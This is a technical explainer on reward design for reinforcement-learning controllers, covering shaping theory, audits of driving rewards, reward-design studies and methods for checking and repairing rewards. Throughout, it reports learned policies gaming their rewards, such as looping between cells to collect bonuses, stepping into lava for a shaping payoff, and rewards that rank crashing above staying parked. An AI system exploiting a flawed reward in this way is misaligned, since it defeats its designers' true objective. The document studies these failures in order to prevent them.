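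Omitting the discount from the formula can change which policy ranks higher. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which describes a method for training real robots to handle objects, considers rewarding the plain increase in progress, $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, before settling on the discounted form. Suppose progress runs from 0 to 1, finishing earns 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.98. One policy reaches 90% progress in its first step but finishes only at step 100. Another shows no progress until it finishes at step 50. On the task reward alone, their returns are 0.14 and 0.37, so the faster policy ranks higher. Adding the plain increase in progress changes the returns to 1.05 and 0.74, which reverses the ranking. With the discounted form, and a potential of zero once the task is finished, the discounted sum of the added rewards is zero for both policies, so the original ranking is preserved.

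### How a run ends

Most training runs do end, and the policy influences where. The leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ can then favour one ending over another.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. Entering one of them earns 0 and entering the other earns 100, but a badly chosen potential is 1,000 at the worthless ending and only 10 at the good one. If the run approaches from a state with zero potential and $\gamma$ is 0.98, the shaped rewards are

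$$\text{worthless ending: } 0 + 0.98 \times 1000 = 980, \qquad \text{good ending: } 100 + 0.98 \times 10 = 109.8$$

The best policy under the shaped reward therefore goes to the wrong place. With this potential, this happens whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the run ends. The two endings then score 0 and 100 again. If the potential rose steadily, this final step cancels the bonuses the learner collected. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that only pass through it.

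Time limits need the same care, because a run that stops after a fixed number of steps can end in any state. Setting the potential to zero at the cutoff preserves the ranking of policies, but *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a drawback. If the only task reward is for reaching the goal, this gives all runs that miss the goal from a given start the same return, whether they stopped one step short or never moved. The paper's method keeps the final potential, which speeds up learning but no longer guarantees that the ranking is preserved. If the time limit is only a training convenience and the learner still accounts for rewards after the cutoff, as the hotel controller does, the potential can be kept at the cutoff, because the estimate of future return includes the terms that would cancel it.

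The potential can also change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving a potential based on a vision-language model's judgements. The potential terms still cancel if the value added on arriving in a state is the value subtracted on leaving it. Bahrpeyma points out that software can break this rule when it reuses stored experience, by updating the arrival value with the latest potential but keeping the old departure value.

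### Moving back and forth between two cells

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) compared shaping rewards on two small simulated navigation tasks. In both, the learner has to cross a nine-by-nine grid from one corner to the opposite one, passing through the single gap in a barrier. The barrier is a wall in one task and lava in the other, and stepping into the lava ends the run with no reward. The layout changes from run to run. Reaching the goal earns up to 1, with a deduction for each step taken, and the time limit is 324 steps.

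One of the rewards they tested repeats the mistake of the bicycle experiment. It rewards a move that brings the learner closer to the goal in a straight line and ignores a move away. Distances are fractions of the starting distance, about 8.5 cells, so one cell of progress earns at most 1/8.5 = 0.118. A learner that moves forward, turns around, moves back and turns around again uses six actions, because each about-turn takes two. Repeating this forever with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a discounted total of

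$$\frac{0.118}{1-0.99^6} \approx 2.0$$

Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that this is of the same order as the return from reaching the goal. For example, an agent one cell short of the goal can step in, which ends the run and earns a task reward of about 0.95 plus a last bonus of 0.118, or roughly 1.1 in total. Turning around and starting to move back and forth is worth about 1.9.

With potential-based shaping, the same loop has a discounted total of at most about 0.06. Even that is not a real gain, because the potential must still be accounted for when the run ends.

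### The experiments

The experiments used PPO with standard settings in 160 training runs of three million steps each. Each condition had ten runs with different random seeds. The policy had no memory and received only a patch of the grid near the learner, either seven by seven or five by five cells. The shaping reward used the full map, but only during training.

Besides the naive bonus, Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested two main potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both were −1 at the start and 0 in the goal or in lava. At the time limit the potential kept its usual value, which left a term of at most 4% of the largest potential. The cancellation holds for each run regardless of what the policy can see, so the limited view did not undermine the theorem.

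The table shows most of the results. "Average success" is the success rate averaged over all of training, and a run "never learned" if its final success rate was below 10%. Early episodes are those in the first 500,000 steps.

| Task and view | Shaping reward | Average success | Runs that never learned, out of 10 | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | None | 0.56 | 1 | 22.5% |
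| Lava, 7×7 | Naive bonus | 0.00 | 10 | 7.7% |
| Lava, 7×7 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 3 | 53.3% |
| Lava, 7×7 | Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0 | 28.9% |
| Lava, 5×5 | None | 0.44 | 2 | 18.7% |
| Lava, 5×5 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 1 | 58.2% |
| Lava, 5×5 | Shortest-path potential | 0.79 | 0 | 43.0% |
| Wall, 5×5 | None | 0.94 | 0 | – |
| Wall, 5×5 | Straight-line potential | 0.82 | 0 | – |
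| Wall, 5×5 | Shortest-path potential | 0.65 | 3 | – |

None of the 20 runs with the naive bonus learned the task. Ten of them were on the wall task with the larger view, where every run without shaping succeeded. The policies moved in loops until time ran out, collecting between 11.0 and 11.5 in undiscounted bonuses. Moving between two cells for 324 steps would give only about 6.4, so the policies had probably found longer loops that spent less time turning. They seldom fell into lava, so they would have ranked best on a safety check that counted only deaths.

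The shortest-path potential helped on the lava task, where the main difficulty was finding the gap. With the larger view and no shaping, 88% of the runs that timed out late in training had not crossed the barrier. A straight line to the goal often points into the barrier, and the straight-line potential produced no detectable improvement. The advantage of the shortest-path potential over no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007).

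### Why the learner walked into lava

The theorem compares policies by their total returns. During training, a learner has only rough estimates of those totals, and it adjusts its policy using the rewards it has just received. Two shaping rewards with the same total can therefore change an untrained policy in different ways.

Lava is a final state, so its potential has to be zero. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so a step into lava earns a shaping reward of 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. A learner that keeps going collects the rest over the following steps and ends with the same discounted shaping total as one that steps into the lava. The two differ only in task reward, which an untrained policy has seldom or never received.

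Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted from this that shaping would cause more deaths early in training. The straight-line potential more than doubled the share of early episodes that ended in lava, and tripled that share with the smaller view. They class these death rates as exploratory, unlike the comparisons of learning speed, most of which they registered in advance.

They also tried to keep the learner away from lava by lowering the straight-line potential in the cells beside it, but early deaths stayed about the same, at 56% compared with 53%. This is a poor way to express caution because, under the formula, the learner loses reward on entering a cell with lower potential and gets it back on leaving, even if it leaves by stepping into the lava. Potential-based shaping cannot lower the ranking that the task reward gives a dangerous policy, and it cannot correct a faulty task reward. If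 a drone's task reward omits motor wear, potential-based shaping preserves the policy that wears out the motors.

### Why some runs got stuck

On the wall task with the smaller view, all ten runs without shaping succeeded, but three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned. Their policies went in loops until the time limit.

One suspected cause of the stuck runs was a small reward for doing nothing. If the learner stays where it is, the potential-based formula gives $(\gamma-1)\Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi$ is negative here, this reward is positive, up to about 0.01 at the starting distance and larger further away. In the stuck runs, episodes that timed out collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for episodes that reached the goal. With discounting, episodes that reached the goal still scored higher.

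Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except in final states, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed to learn. They leave the cause open, but suggest that the network's estimates of returns may have been poor because shaping changes the values it has to learn, and the new values depend on a position that is only partly observable. The scaling of rewards during training is another possible cause.

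Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for Q-learning with a table, shaping with a potential $\Phi(s)$ has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the table's starting values. Given the same experience, a learner with shaping and a learner with the adjusted starting values make identical updates, and under the usual rules for choosing actions they behave identically. A potential is thus an initial guess at how good each state is. If the guess is too low, the time to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, an optimistic guess keeps this growth polynomial.

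The best potential is the true optimal value of each state, but this is unknown before training. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, instead use the learner's current value estimates, multiplied by a constant. Their proof of convergence covers positive constants only up to $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, which is about 0.005 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Across 40 Atari games, a constant of about 2 worked best overall, so shaping can speed up learning outside the range that the theory covers. Shaping can also slow learning when the theorem holds. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) gives no limit on this slowdown, since a bad potential can steer exploration away from the useful states.

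### From a grid to a machine

Khabibullaev and Dandekar used one algorithm with default settings on a grid of 81 cells, which has no momentum, sensor noise, delay or wear. They ran each condition ten times, which is a small sample for a failure that affects two or three runs. Their death and success rates therefore can't be used to predict what would happen on a drone or a robot arm.

The same algebra applies to physical plants. If returning a plant to an earlier condition loses little reward, a bonus for progress without an equal penalty for moving back lets the controller gain reward by looping. A battery controller that earned reward for charging and lost none for discharging would have the same incentive to loop as the bicycle controller. Likewise, if every potential is negative and a crash ends the run, the final correction gives a positive shaping reward for crashing. Whether that leads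 to many crashes depends on the plant and the learner.

A 2026 drone-navigation study cited by Khabibullaev and Dandekar provides some evidence that the choice of distance measure matters. At 9 metres per second, the success rate was 0% with a reward based on straight-line distance and 43.75% with one based on shortest paths. The study's rewards did not have the exact potential-based form, so the result supports using a good distance measure more than it supports the theorem. For walking robots, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes earlier work in which potential-based shaping sped up training, but the gain depended strongly on the quality of the reference motions.

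A learner that crashes repeatedly on its way to a good policy wastes only computing time in a simulator, but on a real machine each crash does damage. The theorem does not rule out these crashes, because it concerns only the policy that is best under the written reward, not the policies the learner tries first.

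## How are rewards chosen in practice, and how can they be checked and repaired?

The shaping theorem shows how to add to an existing task reward without changing which policies are optimal. In practice, most people write that task reward by trial and error. They choose terms and weights, train a policy, watch what it does and adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

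Trial and error removes faults that show up quickly in the trained behaviour. It can miss faults that appear only in rare conditions, after longer training, or with a larger network, as in the traffic simulation where cars controlled by small networks merged but those controlled by larger ones stopped on the slip road. Engineers can find some of these faults before training by calculating the return of an imagined run, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

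### Nineteen papers on learned driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies. They studied ten of the papers closely and wrote to their authors for missing details. Only one of the ten had fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a run. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks and applied them to these rewards.

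| Check | Sign of trouble | A failure is |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | A fault |
| Order of preference | A run that people agree is worse has the higher return | A fault |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a crash risk that people would not accept | A fault |
| Loopholes | The trained policy repeatedly does something undesirable that raises its return | A fault |
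| Missing outcomes | Something people care about does not affect the reward | A warning |
| Overlapping terms | Two terms count the same outcome | A warning |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to make a learner perform better | A warning |
| Incomplete description | The report of the work omits the reward, discount, time step or ending conditions | A warning |

Most of these checks need only the written reward, so they work equally well on a reward that a language model has written.

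Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, and two more arguably did. Examples include rewards for keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or staying in the same lane. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 closely, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy. The count involves some judgement, because when a paper doesn't state its true objective, the reader has to decide which terms are shaping.

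Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error.

### When crashing scores higher than staying parked

To check how each reward ranks outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared two imagined runs. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those, including one from a racing game where a crash hurts nobody, gave a higher return to the run that ends in a crash.

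One of these rewards trained a car to drive through a roundabout. Every tenth of a second, the car earned its speed in metres per second, up to 5, and lost 0.1 for the time taken. A collision cost 10 and leaving the lane cost 1. Knox and colleagues assumed a route of 125 metres at a steady 5 metres per second, so the crash comes after 125 steps:

$$\text{crash halfway: } 125 \times (5 - 0.1) - 10 - 1 = 601.5$$

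$$\text{stay parked for the full 50 seconds: } 500 \times (-0.1) = -50$$

The car collects enough reward to offset the collision penalty in about two steps, or a fifth of a second of driving. The penalty would have to exceed 661.5 for the crash to score lower than staying parked.

These sums leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Discounting would usually make the crash count for even less, because the crash comes at the end of the run.

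### How much crash risk does a reward accept?

The other two rewards ranked the crash below staying parked, but that doesn't show how much risk they allow. To find out, Knox and colleagues added a third run, in which the car arrives safely. Let $G$ be the return of each run and let $p$ be the chance of arriving. Driving and staying parked are equally good under the reward when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

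Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

Driving has a higher expected return than staying parked as long as the probability of crashing is below $1-p$. Suppose the returns are −10 for crashing, −5 for staying parked and 10 for arriving. Then $p$ = 5/20 = 0.25, so a policy that crashes on almost three trips out of four still has a higher expected return than one that stays parked.

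One of the two rewards trained a car to turn left at an intersection. It gave +1 for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Arriving after four seconds earns 0.8, waiting out the 20-second limit earns −1, and crashing halfway earns −10.1. The result is

$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = \frac{9.1}{10.9} = 0.835$$

This reward therefore favours driving whenever the crash risk is below 16.5% per trip. The turn is only about 20 metres long, so a car with that crash risk would have a collision every 0.11 kilometres on average.

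The more cautious of the two rewards required about one kilometre per collision. Knox and colleagues compared this with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash about 2,000 times less often. None of the nine rewards required driving more safely than those teenagers do.

The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the human estimate covers all kinds of driving and counts only collisions reported to the police, while the simulated tasks concentrate on difficult places such as intersections. Even so, these differences probably don't explain a factor of 2,000. The cars were trained in simulators or games, where accepting many crashes may have been practical, but it would be dangerous to treat such a reward as a description of what a real car should do.

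### Could a large penalty teach the car not to move?

The drunk-driver standard of one collision per 2,000 kilometres is equivalent to one collision per 100,000 of those 20-metre turns. Meeting even that standard with the other terms unchanged would require raising the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

An early policy may crash on most of its trips. With a penalty that large, staying parked has a much higher expected return than driving, so the learner may learn not to move and never gather the experience it needs to improve. This is the main argument for lenient collision penalties.

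Knox and colleagues reply that how to define the task is a separate question from how to learn it. Training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or engineers can add shaping openly. For example, they can begin with a small collision penalty and raise it as the policy improves, so that it reaches its true value before the policy is final. Knox and colleagues also point out that no fixed lenient penalty works throughout training, since a penalty that suits a poor driver is too small for a better one.

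The reply is convincing about what the reward should contain, but Knox and colleagues did not train a car this way and list a demonstration as future work. Even with a correct penalty, a policy that crashes once in 100,000 trips has about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 test trips without a crash. The learner and the engineers would therefore learn almost nothing from those trips about whether the policy meets the standard.

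### Terms that are hard to write down

Some outcomes are hard to score with a simple formula. One natural reward for progress is the fraction of the route completed. Suppose one taxi always drops its passenger halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would rather use the taxi that cancels.

Another problem is that overlapping terms count the same harm twice. For example, a term for collisions and a term for repair costs both penalise damage to the car. Deleting the collision term would remove the penalty for injuries to people, and deleting the repair term would remove the penalty for ordinary wear.

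Knox and colleagues suggest setting the weights by assigning a monetary value to every outcome. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. The weights then come from outside the training process, though the designer still has to decide whose costs to include.

A later paper, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), found many of the same weaknesses. It describes many rewards with a single hand-set collision penalty, so a slow bump is penalized as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine of the papers it covers left passenger comfort out of the reward. Some of the reviewed papers also appear in the earlier audit, so the review is only partly independent evidence. Abouelazm and colleagues call for a standard way to validate driving rewards.

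### Rewards that suit only one learner

A designer who adjusts the reward by trial and error until one algorithm learns well may end up with a reward that suits only that algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

The test used a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the moves. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

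Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards, ten times each, under several settings. For each setting, they ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true objective during training. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| What changed | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
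|---|---|---|
| Discount factor (0.99, 0.8 or 0.5) | 5,196 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Learning rate (0.25 or 0.05) | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm (four options) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

Knowing which rewards worked well in one setting was therefore of little help in predicting which would work well in another.

The most extreme case involved two algorithms that use neural networks: DDQN, a version of Q-learning, and A2C, an actor-critic method. With one reward, DDQN kept the agent fed for 232,055 of a million training steps, and A2C for only 107. Booth and colleagues had picked this reward because the gap was so large, so they ran it another 30 times. DDQN then averaged about 139,000 steps and A2C about 15,000, still a large difference.

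Part of the disagreement across discount factors may come from a change in the task itself, because changing the discount factor changes which policy is best. The learning rate and the algorithm don't affect which policy is best. Ranking thousands of rewards also exaggerates small differences, since rewards that perform almost equally well can swap places by chance.

Overfitting matters when engineers compare controllers. If a team tunes its reward with PPO and then tries A2C on the same reward, PPO has an advantage unrelated to the plant. The true objective, used directly as the reward, was the best of the 107 rewards for both algorithms.

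### How experts went wrong on a small grid

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The participants came from four American research universities, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could earn a bonus if their agent did well.

Sixteen of the 30 submitted rewards had a best policy that was wrong for at least one layout of the grid. All 16 failed when the food and water were as far apart as possible. When they were close together, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid.

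The usual mistake was to score each situation by how good it seemed. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. Training maximises the sum of these rewards over the whole run, so a sensible-looking order is not enough. An agent standing at the water earns 0.5 on most steps by drinking whenever it gets thirsty. In the smaller grid, the food can be nine steps away, and the chance of getting there without becoming thirsty is $0.9^9$, or about 39%, so the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and go hungry.

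Most participants (83%) reasoned this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Almost all (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true objective alone.

Twenty-two participants each tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout. Booth and colleagues judged that 15 of the 22 had overfitted, because a reward they had tried and dropped did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This standard is demanding, since someone using PPO has no reason to care how the reward performs with DDQN.

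The study tested mostly students on one toy problem in a one-hour session, so its percentages don't apply to engineers working on a chiller or a battery. But the participants got the reward wrong even though they could picture the whole task, and a physical plant has many more interacting parts.

### Comfort weights in buildings

Reward weights are also often chosen by trial in building control. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 review by Togashi in *Energy and Buildings* covered 79 studies and found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. One study can contain several reward structures, so these 68 may come from fewer than 68 studies.

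Liebeskind and colleagues tested how much the weight matters in a detailed simulation of a house in Brussels with a heat pump. The reward at each step was

$$r = -\ell - w\,c$$

where $\ell$ measures energy use, $c$ is the number of degrees by which the room is outside its comfort limits, and $w$ is the weight on comfort. They tried twelve weights from 0.02 to 2.

The scaling of $\ell$ makes it possible to convert $w$ into an amount of energy. For this 192 m² house, $\ell$ = 1 corresponds to 96 kilowatt-hours a day. Leaving the room one degree outside its limits all day therefore lowers the reward as much as using 1.9 kilowatt-hours at $w$ = 0.02, or 192 kilowatt-hours at $w$ = 2.

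At the lowest weights, the best policy was not to heat the house at all. Between about 0.05 and 0.4, small changes in the weight greatly affected both energy use and comfort. From 0.375 to 2, the learned controllers used only 5% to 9% more energy but cut discomfort by a factor of about seven. A designer who tries only two or three weights could easily miss this pattern.

The same experiment gives some support to the overfitting result in a more realistic setting. Two learning algorithms and an MPC controller could all reach nearly the same compromise between energy and comfort, but needed somewhat different weights. Comparing them at one fixed weight, especially a low one, could make them look much more different than they were.

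A fixed weight may also be wrong for part of the year. Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues let the weights on comfort and energy change with the outdoor temperature, and tested the method in two simulated buildings. This makes the reward more flexible, but the designer also has to choose a rule for changing the weights.

### Checking reward rules with a model checker

Trying imagined runs by hand covers only the runs somebody thinks of. A model checker is a program that searches every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of the plant and either confirms that a rule always holds or finds a case that breaks it. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) applied one to the reward for a simulated car turning left at an intersection.

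Gu wrote the reward as a small machine with four states, called a reward automaton. In normal driving, the totals for safety, progress and comfort all rise steadily. If the car gets too close to an obstacle, the machine moves to another state, where the safety total falls and the other two stop rising. The designer can then test a rule such as this one:

$$\text{whenever the car is too close: } \quad w_1\,S + w_2\,C + w_3\,P \le 0$$

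Here $S$, $C$ and $P$ are the accumulated rewards for safety, comfort and progress. If the checker finds a run that breaks the rule, the car can accumulate enough progress reward to offset dangerous driving.

Gu found this error while choosing weights for an ordinary reward formula, whose accumulated reward for progress exceeded its penalty for unsafe situations. The reward queries took less than 20 seconds to run. Without a safety filter, training took 311 seconds and 500 episodes with the formula, but 15 seconds and 20 episodes with the automaton. With a safety filter, the two took about the same time.

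The formula that Gu settled on was

$$r = 10\,\text{safe} + (5 + 100\,\text{goal})\,\text{progress} + \text{comfort}$$

where each word stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A comfortable step that is safe but makes no progress earns 11, and an unsafe one that makes progress earns 6, which is the right order. But an unsafe step that brings the car into the goal area can earn 106. A model checker finds only violations of the rules that the designer gives it, so somebody still has to think of this case.

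The same tool can show before training that a task is impossible. If no safe path to the goal exists, no reward will produce a safe policy. In Gu's scenario, it took less than three seconds to confirm that such a path existed.

All these answers depend on the model. When Gu made the number format coarser or the sensor readings less frequent, the car could get too close to an obstacle even with a safety filter from the checker. Computing that filter took 35 seconds, and in earlier experiments the time grew exponentially with the length of the drive. The evidence comes from one simulated scenario, and Gu did not compare designers who used the checker with designers who didn't.

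### Correcting a reward from comparisons

A model checker helps when engineers can state the rule they want. Often they can only recognise bad behaviour when it is in front of them. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use this ability to correct a proxy reward. Their method keeps the designer's formula and learns a correction $g$, which is a neural network:

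$$\hat r = r_{\text{proxy}} + g$$

The method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record some runs of this policy, and some runs of a reference policy such as an existing controller.
3. Have a person choose the better run in each pair.
4. Adjust $g$ so that the preferred runs tend to have higher returns.

The step that fits $g$ uses a standard formula for the probability that a person prefers run A to run B:

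$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)}}$$

In the merging example from the traffic simulation, the proxy reward was average speed, which gave 25 if the last car merged and 27 if it stayed stopped on the slip road. With these numbers as the returns, the formula gives only a 12% chance that a person would prefer the run with merging. If people do prefer it, the correction has to change one of the returns. Subtracting 4 from the return of the run without merging raises the probability to 88%.

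Adding 4 to the run with merging would fit the comparison equally well. The method favours subtraction because most known cases of reward hacking involve behaviour that the proxy rewards too highly. Raising the merging run's return could also reward poor actions in the reference run. The method tries not to change the proxy where it already ranks the runs as the person did. Both tendencies weaken over time, so the correction can still raise rewards if that is needed to fit the comparisons.

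Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on a gridworld and on the traffic, COVID and insulin simulations that Pan and colleagues had used. For insulin, they reversed the earlier setup by making the patient's health the true objective and the cost of treatment the proxy. In all four environments, the final policies did better than the reference policy and at least as well as those from every competing method. The advantage was clearest after the first few corrections. In the traffic simulation, learning a reward entirely from comparisons worked about as well.

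In these tests, a program made the choices in place of people because expert judgements would have cost too much. It used the true reward, with some random errors. People may judge long runs less consistently, and they can judge only what they are shown. Someone comparing videos of two drone flights would not notice hot motors, so the comparison would have to include temperature and current readings.

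Training for longer on the repaired rewards gave the same or better results for traffic and COVID, but eventually made the insulin policy worse. The insulin repair therefore worked for the amount of training used to make it, but failed under stronger optimisation.

### Refusing to learn from suspicious rewards

Some exploits appear only when the learner happens to find them, for example when a faulty sensor starts indicating success. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method intended to stop the learner from adopting such an exploit.

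Their method starts with data that contain no exploits. The learner uses them to build a model that predicts rewards, along with the usual estimates of future return. When a new reward differs sharply from the prediction, the learner makes two temporary copies of itself and trains one with the new experience and one without it. The method then simulates both policies and scores them with the learner's current estimates. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the learner discards that experience.

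The guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are. If they are never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$. For example, if the error is at most 5 points, it rejects any experience that would lower the return by more than 10. Nothing ensures that the error is small in practice.

Training the two copies for many steps was important. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after a single update, the method often failed. The policy changed only after the return estimates had begun to favour the exploit, so the same estimates rated the change as an improvement.

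They tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots. In one robot task, a jointed arm received a one-off reward of 50 for holding its tip in a small region unrelated to its target. In another, a four-legged robot received a bonus when hard impacts upset a simulated motion sensor. Ordinary learners exploited these faults. Learners using the new method did about as well on the true objective as learners trained directly on the true reward.

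A simpler approach, which kept the original reward model fixed and tested no new experience, did nearly as well as the full method. It matched the learners trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed where the original model contained errors. The full method's extra steps were worthwhile in those cases, though it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train on the robot tasks.

The method would be harder to use on a real plant. In all but one set of tests, it simulated the two policies with the exact rules of the environment, whereas an engineer would need a good model of the plant. The method also resets the environment after rejecting an experience, which is easy in a simulator but impossible in an occupied hotel.

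The method cannot correct a reward that was wrong from the start. If the starting data include the bicycle's bonus for riding towards the goal, the learner's estimates include it too, so the rewards for riding in circles match those estimates. The method also cannot correct the drone reward that left out motor wear, because the learner's estimates would leave it out too.

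## What goes wrong when the controller's inputs leave out part of the state?

Even a reward that exactly matches the true objective can't make up for missing inputs. In the hotel room, for example, no change to the reward would give the controller the walls' temperature.

Other plants have hidden variables too, and these have several physical causes:

- Unmeasured motion or stored energy. A position sensor doesn't show how fast a part is moving or in which direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Optimal Control of Hot Water Systems* (2018) considers a tank with one thermometer halfway up, which doesn't show how much heat the rest of the tank holds.
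- Wear and fouling. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that a plant probably has no sensors for worn joints or for build-up in its pipes. As a pump loses efficiency, the same command moves less water.
- Faulty sensors. A reading can contain random noise, stick at an old value or drop out and leave a default value in its place. The controller may have no input that shows which readings are wrong.
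- Delay. Sensing, computing and communication all take time, and a safety check can hold up a command. *Robotic Packaging Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a packaging machine whose designers added extra delay on purpose, so that a new belt speed would take effect only after the robots had finished the picks already scheduled.
- Lower-level controllers. A learned policy often sends its commands to another controller, which changes them. In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy adjusts a thermostat's target and leaves the heating to a PID loop. The integral term in such a loop is a running total of past errors, so it is another hidden variable.

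A lower-level controller can also make the training data misleading. *PhysQ* (2022) assumes that a backup controller protects comfort in a building and that the learner doesn't know its settings. If the learner requests no heat in a cold room, the backup controller may turn on the heating anyway. The data then show the room warming up after a command for no heat. Ruelens and colleagues include the actions the equipment actually carried out among the learner's inputs, because those actions indicate how much energy went into the house.

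### One reading for two states

When two states produce the same inputs, the learner treats them as one and averages their values. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem as state aliasing.

A cart has to balance a pole by moving left or right, but its controller receives only the positions of the cart and the pole, not their velocities. When the pole is upright, the cart should move left if the pole is falling left and right if it is falling right, but the controller can't tell from the positions alone which way the pole is falling.

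| Pole is falling | Value of pushing left | Value of pushing right |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 10 | 2 |
| To the right | 2 | 10 |
| Stored value if both are equally common | 6 | 6 |

The stored values are the same for both pushes, although the choice matters greatly in both states. If the pole was falling to the left in three-quarters of the training data, the stored values become 8 and 4. The controller then always pushes left, which is wrong whenever the pole is falling to the right. More data of the same kind would only make these averages more precise.

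In *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022) ran this test in simulation. A Q-learner with a neural network received the two positions without the speeds and learned almost nothing. A second learner, with an added network that summarised past readings, solved the task. The results were similar when the task was to drive an underpowered car up a hill and the learners received only the car's position. The paper shows a single run of each learner, so the results illustrate the problem but don't measure how often it occurs.

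*Direct Load Control of Thermostatically Controlled Loads Based on Sparse Observations* (2017) provides a similar result for heating. It simulates a house with a heat pump and gives the learner neither the air temperature nor the temperature of the building's mass. One learner, based on decision trees, did only 1.5% better than no control. The paper attributes this to the learner's failure to extract useful features from the information it had, so the 1.5% doesn't show how much the missing temperatures alone reduced performance.

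### A command that arrives one step late

Delay causes aliasing even when every sensor is perfect. Let $x$ be the water level in a tank, measured from its target, and let $u$ be the amount of water the controller adds. If the water arrives at once, the level follows $x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)$, and the rule $u(t) = -x(t)$ removes the whole error in one step.

Now suppose a long pipe delays the water by one step:

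$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t-1)$$

The tank starts one unit too high with no water on the way. The same rule now produces this sequence:

| Step $t$ | Level $x(t)$ | Command on its way $u(t-1)$ | New command $u(t) = -x(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
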